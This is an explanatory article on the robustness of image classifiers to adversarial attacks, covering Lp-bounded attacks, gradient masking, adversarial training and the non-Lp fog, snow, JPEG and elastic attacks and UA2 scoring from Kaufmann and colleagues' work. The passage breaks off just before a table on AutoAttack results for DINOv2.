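# Robustness of large vision models to adversarial attacks outside the Lp norms they were trained on

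## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and Lp-bounded training

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers usually compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the better ones label more than 85% of its test photographs correctly. The same networks can fail completely when an attacker alters the images. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an attack reduced the accuracy of a large network named ConvNeXt-V2 from 87.3% to 0.0% without changing any pixel value by more than 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a difference people barely notice.

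The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. This works reasonably well against the kind of change the developer trained on, which has nearly always been a small change in pixel values. But images can also be altered by fog, heavy compression or warping, and an attacker can use kinds of change the developer didn't choose.

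### Norms, budgets and attackers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) broadly defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. It uses a narrower definition for experiments. Given a natural image x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′. Without the distance limit, an attacker could paint a cat over a dog, and "cat" would then be the correct label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes these attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model, rather than poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training.

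For D most researchers take an Lp norm of the pixel change. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, 150,528 values in all, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Write δ for the list of changes to those values. The general formula is

‖δ‖p = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line length, and L∞ (the limit as p grows) is the largest change to any single value. ε is the attacker's budget. An L∞ budget of 4/255 lets every value change by up to 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. That is a tight limit, since OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) includes a picture with changes of up to 32 steps that a person can still classify. Other common budgets on ImageNet are an L2 distance of 2 or 5 and an L1 distance of 75.

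These budgets allow quite different changes to an image. An L∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change all 150,528 values by up to that amount, which adds up to an L2 distance of about 6.1 and an L1 distance of about 2,360. An L1 budget of 75 lets the attacker change 75 values from 0 to 1, but then no others. So even among Lp norms, a network that withstands one attack may not withstand another.

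Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how the output changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against the white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. A model that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

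### How an attack searches

An image has far too many possible alterations for anyone to try them all, so attackers follow the gradient. The network's loss, usually cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the pixels shows which way to push each value to make the loss rise. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, repeats one update:

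x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label and α for the step size. The projection Π moves any value that a step has carried outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The update uses the sign of the gradient because, under an L∞ budget, the attacker gains most by moving every value by the same amount.

The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD might stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses.

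Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after a named attack at a named budget. This is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, because an attack such as PGD can miss a damaging change that exists, and the image then still counts as correctly labelled.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. Sometimes the only cause is numerical rounding. Suppose a network's raw score for the correct class is 120 points higher than every other score. After conversion to probabilities, the wrong classes get about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for the 32-bit numbers in common use. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, and PGD has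 no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces the lead to 1.2 and restores the gradient without changing any predicted label.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested PGD on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. With the network's original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack estimated the network's robustness much more accurately.

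Other defences mask gradients by design, for instance by adding randomness or by passing the image through a filter that has no derivative. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had set. When a filter's output was close to its input, for example, they ran the image through the filter as usual but computed the gradient as though the filter were absent. Adversarial training was one of the two methods that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

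Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking. A defense is suspicious if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack. It is also suspicious if an attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images, since such an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square. The problem persists, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a more recent case, in which a plot of the loss surface showed so many spikes that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed.

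AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer to the part of this problem that a fixed procedure can solve. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far, so nobody has to tune a step size.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same when someone multiplies all the scores by a constant.
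- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box search of 5,000 queries that never uses a gradient and so is immune to masking.

In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the public leaderboard *RobustBench* on AutoAttack. They also invite adaptive attacks, which people design against a particular defence, because defenders can tune a model to a fixed test. AutoAttack searches only within Lp budgets, and robustness scores for fog or warping have no equally established check. This is one reason Kaufmann and colleagues exclude defences that prevent attackers from computing gradients.

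### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E(x,y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may make, for example all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If training could make the loss small for every δ in S, no allowed attack would succeed, but this would not guarantee robustness to changes outside S.

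In practice the network learns by a sequence of small steps. For CIFAR-10, one step of Mądry and colleagues' method goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the network as it stands. They used 7 iterations with steps of 2 and a total budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.
3. Feed the attacked images to the network with their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights this time, and change the weights so as to lower the loss.

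The next batch requires a new attack on the updated weights. Danskin's theorem justifies the third step because it shows that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Seven attack iterations and one weight update take about eight times the computation of an ordinary training step. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used only two iterations.

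Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. In Kaufmann and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a standard network's clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 63.9% with adversarial training at 4/255, and to 54.5% at 8/255.

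Network size also affects robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, though they could learn to classify unaltered images. This is probably because a boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complex than one that only separates the images. Singh and colleagues reached 50.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 with a network of 28.6 million weights, and 56.3% with large networks.

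### Network families and pretraining

Four families of network account for most of the evidence on large models.

ResNet is a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters over the image, so each unit responds to a small neighbourhood, and the resolution drops in stages. Shortcut connections add each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks trainable. The fifty-layer version, ResNet-50, is the usual baseline.

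ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet. It keeps the convolutions and the shrinking in stages, and borrows details of its design from transformers.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers then apply attention, a weighted mixing that lets each square use information from every other square, starting in the first layer.

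Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows, shifts the windows between layers so that information passes between neighbouring ones, and reduces the resolution of its feature maps in stages, as a convolutional network does.

Developers often pretrain such a network on another task or a larger collection of images before training it on the target task. Supervised pretraining uses labelled images, typically ImageNet itself or a larger version with about 21,000 classes. In self-supervised pretraining, the task comes from the images alone, such as filling in hidden patches, so developers can use far more images. Meta's vision transformer DINOv2 was pretrained this way. Image-text contrastive pretraining, which OpenAI's CLIP made popular, trains an image network and a text network together so that a photograph and its caption get similar internal representations and mismatched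 pairs get dissimilar ones.

Training methods that don't usually involve an attacker can still help a defence. When Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from the weights of an ordinary, fully trained ImageNet classifier instead of random weights, the L∞ robust accuracy of a small vision transformer rose from 31.8% to 39.1%.

### An edge moved by one pixel

An Lp budget can exclude changes that people would call small. If a picture 224 pixels high is black on its left half and white on its right, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 224 × 3 = 672 values change, each by the full range of 1.

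| Norm | Size of the shift | Common budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 4/255 | about 64 |
| L2 | √672 ≈ 25.9 | 5 | about 5 |
| L1 | 672 | 75 | about 9 |

The shifted picture lies far outside all three budgets, yet a person sees almost no difference. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) points out that images close in an Lp norm look alike, but the converse need not hold. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tried a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels on each ImageNet test image, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76% to 31%. Gradient steps were much weaker than the grid search because the loss surface for rotations and shifts has many local maxima. Gradient attacks outside the Lp setting can therefore fail even when no defence masks the gradients.

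Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp budgets are highly limited and match real threats poorly. They defend these budgets as well-defined, and argue that a model that fails against Lp attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This argument doesn't show what success against Lp attacks implies about other attacks, and neither does the training objective, which covers only the set S. The first question is therefore whether a network trained against, say, L∞ changes also resists fog, warping or compression that it never met in training. OpenAI reported in 2019 that it often does not, and that hardening a model further against one attack can weaken it against another.

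The second question is whether carryover grows with network size and the amount of pretraining data. Mądry and colleagues' results on network size make this plausible for the attack used in training, but provide little evidence about other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues' results complicate the question, because some of their large pretrained models have no measurable L∞ robustness but still keep part of their accuracy under non-Lp attacks. Larger models are also more accurate on clean images, so higher accuracy under attack may only reflect a better classifier.

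## How fog, snow, JPEG and elastic attacks are built

Foggy or warped photographs alone are not enough to test whether L∞ training helps against fog or warping. The tester also needs to search for the fog or warp that most harms the network, just as PGD searches for the most harmful pixel changes. Kaufmann and colleagues released nineteen attacks of this kind, eighteen of them new.

The paper has two editions, one from 2019 by Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and others, and one from 2023 with Max Kaufmann as first author. The editions are easy to confuse because both use the name ImageNet-UA for a test suite, but the attacks, images and scores differ.

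### Searching over hidden variables

The nineteen attacks share one recipe. Each is a differentiable function A that takes an image x and a list of hidden variables δ, and returns an altered image:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

The hidden variables δ might be the brightness of individual snowflakes or the distance each pixel moves. Some attacks limit δ with an L2 norm and others with an L∞ norm, and the perturbation set is every image that A can produce from a δ within the budget. The ordinary L∞ attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ. In the other attacks, the limit on δ does not limit the change in pixel values, which can be very large.

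The search is PGD again, with δ in place of the pixels. For an L∞ bound, one step is

δ(t+1) = Π[ δ(t) + α · sign(∇δ L(f(A(x, δ(t))), y)) ]

where f is the network. The computer first works out how the loss changes with each pixel of the altered image, as in an ordinary attack. The derivative of A gives the effect of each hidden variable on each pixel, and the chain rule combines the two. This is why A has to be differentiable. The search starts from a random δ and, for the eight attacks that make up the later suite, takes 80 to 100 steps. (The formula in the paper asks for the δ with the smallest loss. If y is the true label that must be a slip, since a small loss means a correct answer.)

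In the early version of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper, the attacker picks one wrong class at random for each image and takes 200 steps to push the network towards it. Such an attack usually succeeds less often than one that accepts any wrong class.

Kaufmann and colleagues chose this method because attacks that use image generators are hard to bound and brute-force searches are slow, whereas most of the new attacks take little longer than PGD on pixels. One drawback is that budgets can't be compared across attacks, since an L2 budget of 15 on snowflakes measures something different from one of 0.25 on a warp. The researchers therefore had to choose a sensible budget for each attack separately.

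### JPEG and elastic

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks, normally 8 × 8 pixels, and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from flat to finely chequered. It then rounds the weights to save space. To display the image, a computer adds the weighted patterns back together.

The JPEG attack changes the weights. The early edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper writes its constraint as

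‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖p ≤ ε

where JPEG stands for the transform without the rounding. The attacker searches for a damaging set of weights and then reverses the transform to get pixels. Rounding would spoil the search, because a rounded number stays the same under a tiny change and its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. The later edition borrows a way round this from earlier work by Shin and Song. Each weight affects every pixel in its block, so the altered image has faint ripples and visible block edges, like a file that someone has compressed too hard. Of the eight core attacks this is probably the closest to an ordinary pixel attack.

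The elastic attack moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The hidden variables form a field V that gives each position (i, j) a small displacement, and the new value at (i, j) is the old value at position (i, j) + V(i, j). That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the nearest four. If V(i, j) is 0.3 of a pixel straight down, the new value is 0.7 times the pixel's old value plus 0.3 times the old value of the pixel below. The average changes smoothly with V, so PGD has a gradient to follow.

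The elastic attack smooths its displacement field because moving every pixel independently would turn the image into scrambled noise. In the early edition, PGD searches over a rough field W, in which no displacement exceeds ε pixels along either axis, and a Gaussian filter 25 pixels wide turns W into V. Neighbouring pixels then move together, and the image bends like a rubber sheet. Smoothing is a weighted average, so displacements in V also stay within ε along each axis. Moving a black-and-white boundary by one pixel needs only ε = 1, although the resulting change in pixel values is far outside the common Lp budgets.

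Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradient steps were poor at finding rotations and shifts that fool a network. Those attacks have only three adjustable numbers, while a warp of a 224 × 224 image has 100,352, which probably makes gradient steps more effective. The search is still hard, and the early team used 30 steps per batch when training networks against the elastic attack, compared with 10 for the other attacks.

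### Snow, fog and Gabor

The snow, fog and Gabor noise attacks each add a pattern that a graphics program would normally generate from random numbers, but the attacker chooses those numbers.

For snow, the program starts with a grid of zeros with a few non-zero points scattered over it. It slides a small filter over the grid to spread each point into a flake, then lays the flakes over the photograph. The hidden variables are the values at the non-zero points, which set each flake's brightness. The attacker can make one flake bright and another invisible but cannot move them.

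The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing clouds and landscapes. The algorithm sets values at the four corners of a square and gives the centre their average plus a random offset. It does the same for the midpoint of each side, then repeats the process on the smaller squares with smaller offsets until every point has a value. Early offsets brighten or darken large areas, and later ones affect only small patches. The attack chooses the offsets by gradient descent instead of at random. The result looks like uneven fog over the image, thicker where that makes the network more likely to misclassify the image.

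Fog is one of the six attacks in the early suite. The later suite has eight core attacks, which make up the score, and eleven extras, which include fog. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the core attacks for their variety and their effect on networks of different sizes, and left the extras for tuning defences and for fuller tests. A developer can therefore tune a defence on fog and still report a valid score on the later suite, but a good score is not direct evidence of robustness to fog.

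Gabor noise consists of many small patches of parallel stripes, each fading out towards its edges. The program again starts from a mostly empty grid, whose values are the hidden variables, and places one of these patches, called a kernel, at each non-zero point. The altered photograph looks as though overlapping stripes were printed across it.

### The other core attacks

Wood draws wood-grain rings using the pattern sin(√(x² + y²)), a wave that spreads out from a centre. The hidden variables change the formula's input coordinates, which bends the rings. Glitch turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar, so the result looks like a damaged video file. Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the photograph, and the attacker adjusts the colour inside each polygon and the brightness of the pixels along its border. Pixel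 divides the image into blocks and blends each block towards its average colour, and one hidden variable per block controls the degree of blending.

The additional attacks include one that changes hue, saturation and brightness, one that shifts blocks of the image, one that twists the image into whirlpools, and one that overlays grey bars and alters only the pixels in them. Another blends in a photograph of a different class, so at a high perturbation budget the correct label becomes doubtful.

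### What the search adds

Leaving the hidden variables at their random starting values separates the damage done by the pattern alone from the damage added by the search. The table gives Kaufmann and colleagues' results for the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, in per cent. The network scored 75.2% on clean images in the experiments used for the third and fourth columns, and 76.1% in the main results, used for the last column.

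| Attack | Bound on δ | Random δ | Optimised δ (1,000 images) | Optimised δ (main results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L∞, 3/255 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | L2, 0.25 | 62.8 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| Snow | L2, 15 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Gabor | L∞, 0.04 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 0.9 |
| Wood | L∞, 0.05 | 55.7 | 30.8 | 6.3 |
| Glitch | L∞, 0.05 | 55.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞, 0.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
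| Pixel | L2, 5 | 74.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 56.4 | 13.2 | 1.6 |

Random snow and random pixelation barely reduce accuracy, and nearly all the damage comes from the search. Kaleidoscope is the exception. Random polygons alone reduce the ResNet-50 to 6.3% accuracy, so the network's score on this attack mostly reflects how poorly it handles unusual images. Other networks do much better on random polygons. A small ConvNeXt-V2 keeps 60.7% accuracy, which the search then reduces to 3.5%.

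The two optimised averages, 13.2 and 1.6, are for the same kind of network and apparently the same attacks. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000 images, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't explain it. In a separate comparison, the same network scores 55.2 with random variables and 1.6 with optimised ones, so optimising the variables has a large effect whichever figure is right.

They also compared gradient search with a random search that tries 1,000 settings per image. Average accuracy was 74.1% under random search and 7.2% under gradient search. They don't name the network, but it is unlikely to be the ResNet-50, because a single random setting already lowers that network's accuracy to about 56%, and the worst of 1,000 settings should lower it at least as much. The result supports gradient search in general, but these accuracies can't be compared directly with those in the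 table.

Random and optimised attacks can rank networks in opposite orders, so testing only with random snow and fog would suggest that adversarial training had made the network worse. Under random versions of the eight attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2, compared with 40.6 for one with L∞ training at 8/255 and 43.2 for one with L2 training at a budget of 5. Under optimised versions, the ordinary network scored 1.6, and the adversarially trained ones scored 10.0 and 13.9 respectively. The random results agree better with those on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet test pictures with random noise, blur, weather and compression, where both adversarially trained networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

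The early edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper reports a similar result for single attacks. Training against increasingly large JPEG attacks kept improving resistance to JPEG attacks. Accuracy under ordinary JPEG compression fell, though it stayed above that of a normally trained network. The early team attributed the drop to lost clean accuracy, because ordinary compression is mild and the extra robustness doesn't make up for the network's new mistakes on easy images.

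None of these searches is sure to find the worst case. The early team wrote that they were not confident PGD came close to it for elastic, fog, Gabor and snow, though it gave a strong attack in most cases. Their main results barely changed when they used 50 steps instead of 200, so the search probably did not stop too soon, but it could still have settled on a poor local maximum of the loss. The measured accuracy may therefore be too high, as with PGD on pixels.

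### Attacks made on one network and used on another

A black-box attacker can build an altered image on their own network and try it on someone else's. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with four networks and 1,000 test images. Each row of the table is a network under attack, and each of the last four columns is the network used to optimise the attack. The numbers are average accuracy over the eight core attacks.

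| Network under attack | Random δ | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Swin-small, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 13.2 | 43.2 | 42.1 | 37.0 |
| ViT-small | 69.2 | 60.0 | 6.5 | 57.3 | 53.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 12.2 | 65.3 |
| Swin-small, L∞-trained | 58.2 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 21.4 |

Attacks optimized on one network and applied to another lower accuracy by 7 to 20 points more than random ones, but by far less than attacks optimized on the target network itself. How well they transfer varies a lot by attack. Snow transfers well. Flakes optimized on the ViT reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.8% to 38.1%, while an ordinary L∞ attack at 4/255, also optimized on the ViT, reduced it only from 74.1% to 67.9%. Wood doesn't transfer at all. In all twelve pairings of different networks, accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the result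 for random rings, and was often slightly above it.

Attacks built against the Swin with L∞ training were the most damaging to all three other networks. A likely reason is that fooling a defended network takes bigger, more visible changes, which also disrupt other networks. The early version of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper shows this effect in pictures. Many attacks look slight when built against an undefended network and obvious when built against a defended one, with elastic as the main exception.

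### Earlier attacks outside the Lp norms

Several groups had built attacks outside the Lp norms before either edition appeared. Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted images, but their grid search is impractical for an attack with thousands of variables. In 2018, Chaowei Xiao and others used gradients to warp images. Theirs is the only core attack that Kaufmann and colleagues did not invent, though Kaufmann's group added the smoothing so that it would work on high-resolution images. Cassidy Laidlaw and Soheil Feizi (2019) transformed the colour space of the image instead of adding separate noise to each pixel. A year later, Laidlaw, Feizi and Sahil Singla bounded the attack by an estimate of how different two images look to a person.

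Most of these methods appeared one at a time, and each covered one kind of change, so a defence that resisted warps might never have been tested against colour shifts. Nineteen attacks were put behind one interface so that a tester could run all of them on any network and any dataset with the same few lines of code.

### A fog attack on satellite images

Work on weather attacks continues in narrower fields. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked classifiers that sort aerial and satellite photographs into types of land use, where haze is so common that an analyst would hardly notice more of it. Their attack, FogFool, starts from Perlin noise, another standard graphics method for clouds. It adds up six layers of this noise, each twice as fine and half as strong as the one before, to get a fog mask C with values between 0 and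 1. The altered image is

x′ = 0.6 · (0.8 · C + 0.2) + 0.4 · x

so the fog supplies 60% of each pixel and the photograph 40%. The attack then adjusts C for 20 steps along the sign of the gradient, with momentum, and blurs the mask slightly after each step to keep it smooth.

FogFool's settings imply an L∞ budget, although Zhuang and colleagues set no ε and present this as a departure from Lp budgets. Each step changes a mask value by at most 1/255, so 20 steps change it by at most 20/255. The mask enters the image with a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so every pixel of the final image is within about 9.6/255 of its value under the unoptimised fog. FogFool therefore amounts to a heavy layer of random fog followed by a fairly ordinary small L∞ search, with some smoothing.

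With fog alone at this density, most of the eight convolutional networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. After the 20 steps, the attack changed the prediction on 96.8% of correctly classified images in a dataset of 21 land-use classes, and on 99.96% in a larger dataset with 44 classes. Plain PGD on pixels did about as well, with 99.8% and 99.97%. None of these networks had adversarial training, so near-total success was to be expected, and the experiment doesn't show how an adversarially trained network would do.

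Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the fog transfers between networks, optimising it on three together and trying it on five others. On the larger dataset it fooled each of the five more than 74% of the time, and one of them 91% of the time, far more often than the pixel attacks they compared it with. On the smaller dataset the average success rate was 51.6%. They argue that fog transfers because it changes broad, smooth areas, which different networks respond to in similar ways, while fine pixel noise relies on the peculiarities of a single network. The snow result on ImageNet fits this explanation, but wood grain is also a broad pattern and did not transfer. Part of FogFool's advantage may also come from the fog itself, which hides more than half of the photograph before the search begins.

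## How robustness to unseen attacks is measured

A test of robustness to unseen attacks has to settle which attacks count, how strong each should be, and how to combine the results. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy over random images and random attackers:

E over (x, y) and A of [ min over x′ in S(A, x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

S(A, x) is the perturbation set of attacker A for image x, and 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier f gives the right label and 0 otherwise. Because the minimum is inside the average, each attacker uses its most damaging perturbation on each image but can't use another attacker's method. If the list contains only an L∞ attack, the formula gives ordinary robust accuracy.

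Kaufmann and colleagues don't allow defenders to train on any attack used in the test. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) lets the training and test attacks overlap, because a real attacker can still use known attacks. When they overlap, the score combines robustness to the attacks used in training with robustness that carries over to unseen ones.

### UAR and mUAR

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks. An accuracy of 40% is poor against a mild attack, but against a severe one it may be as good as any known defence achieves. The early edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper therefore compares each model with models trained against the attack in question. Its adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy against attack A at size ε that the early team could get by training a ResNet-50 on A itself. (They could train at a different size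 from the test size, which sometimes helped.) The score for one attack is Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR, which covers six sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the accuracy of the model under test. A score of 100 means that its total accuracy equaled that of ResNet-50s trained on that attack, and a larger network could score above 100.

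The six ATA values for fog are 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9 and 64.7, which add up to 449.6. For JPEG they are 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8 and 1.1, which add up to 356.2. If a model averaged 40% accuracy against both attacks, its six accuracies would add up to 240 for each, and it would score 53 on fog and 67 on JPEG. The JPEG score is higher because even networks trained against the large JPEG attacks have low accuracy on them.

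The formula adds up the accuracies before dividing, which keeps the score stable. At the largest JPEG size, a model with 3.3% accuracy has three times the ATA. If each size had its own ratio, the ratio for this size would be 300 and would outweigh the other five.

The early suite's overall score is the mean over six attacks:

mUAR = (1/6) × [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)]

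mUAR includes an L1 attack because the early team expected defenders to train against L∞ or L2, so it is not purely a measure of robustness to non-Lp attacks. The team published its ATA values, so a tester needs 36 attack runs and no adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mUAR of 14.0.

### Choosing the size of each attack

The early team used six sizes because results from a single size can be misleading. A ResNet-50 they trained against large L2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic warps well but failed against large ones. They chose the sizes for each attack as follows.

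1. The smallest size is the largest ε at which a network trained on the attack still scores about as well as an ordinary network on clean images. On their 100-class subset of ImageNet, this meant within 3 points of 87%.
2. The largest size is the smallest ε that either takes the trained network below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.
3. They doubled ε repeatedly from the smallest size to the largest and computed the ATA at each step.
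4. They kept the six sizes whose ATA values were closest to those of the L∞ attack, which were 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9.

For Gabor noise, doubling from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten sizes, of which 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600 were kept. This selection usually makes the attacks roughly equal in difficulty. But at the largest fog size, the ResNet-50 still had 64.7% accuracy, compared with 12.9% for L∞, presumably because the fog could not be made thicker without also hiding the object from people. Dividing by ATA corrects for some of the remaining difference.

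The later edition is simpler. It has a low, a medium and a high size for each attack, for example 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for elastic and 10, 15 and 25 for snow, and most of its results use the medium size. Kaufmann and colleagues ran extensive searches for the most effective step sizes and checked that people could still label the medium images, but they give no rule for choosing the sizes. They also dropped the division by ATA. Their score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is a plain average over the eight core attacks:

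UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A)

A UA2 of 25 means 25% accuracy on average, while an mUAR of 25 means a quarter of the accuracy that the trained ResNet-50s achieve, so the two scores can't be compared.

### A worked UA2 score

Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ViT-Base trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 76.8%. Under the eight attacks, its accuracy was 52.6% on JPEG, 26.3% on elastic, 47.2% on wood, 13.8% on glitch, 8.1% on kaleidoscope, 11.9% on pixel, 27.1% on snow and 19.5% on Gabor. Its UA2, the mean of these accuracies, was 25.8%.

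The highest UA2 score in the main results is 27.7, for the large version of Meta's DINOv2, which had no adversarial training. Random variation is unlikely to explain its 1.9-point lead over the ViT-Base, since the standard deviation of UA2 over five random seeds was 0.1 or less for the two ResNet-50s checked. But the lead depends on the choice of attacks. DINOv2 scores 46.2 on the kaleidoscope attack, where the ViT-Base scores 8.1. Without kaleidoscope, DINOv2 would average 25.1 and the ViT-Base 28.3.

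### Average accuracy and union accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every attack on the list. For the ViT-Base it cannot exceed 8.1%, the model's accuracy under kaleidoscope alone. It equals 8.1% only if every image the model labels correctly under kaleidoscope is also labeled correctly under the other seven attacks, and it could be as low as zero. The exact value can't be calculated from the eight separate accuracies.

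The same reasoning applies to the networks in the table, which Kaufmann and colleagues also tested. The last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies, in per cent, and union accuracy can be no higher than this.

| Network | Adversarial training | UA2 | Upper limit on union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 27.7 | 14.2 (snow) |
| ViT-Base | L∞, 4/255 | 25.8 | 8.1 (kaleidoscope) |
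| ConvNeXt-Base | L∞, 4/255 | 22.3 | 2.5 (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 13.9 | 0.3 (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 | none | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |

UA2 estimates how a model would do against an attacker who uses one method from the list, chosen without regard to the model. Union accuracy is the right measure for an attacker who can try all eight on each image and submit whichever works. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a higher UA2 than the ResNet-50 with L2 training, but this attacker would defeat it on practically every image with the JPEG attack alone. Adding attacks to the list can lower union accuracy but never raise it, and one attack that no model resists brings every model to zero. Union accuracy would then not show a model's improvement against the other attacks, while UA2, as an average, would still rise.

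### How far PGD scores can be trusted

DINOv2 also did surprisingly well on the ordinary L∞ attack. It kept 15.3% accuracy at 4/255, while other large networks without adversarial training had 0.0%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore tested it again with two parts of AutoAttack. They first ran Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, then added its targeted version, which pushes each image towards particular wrong classes. They ran the same attacks on a ResNet-50 with L∞ training at 8/255 for comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

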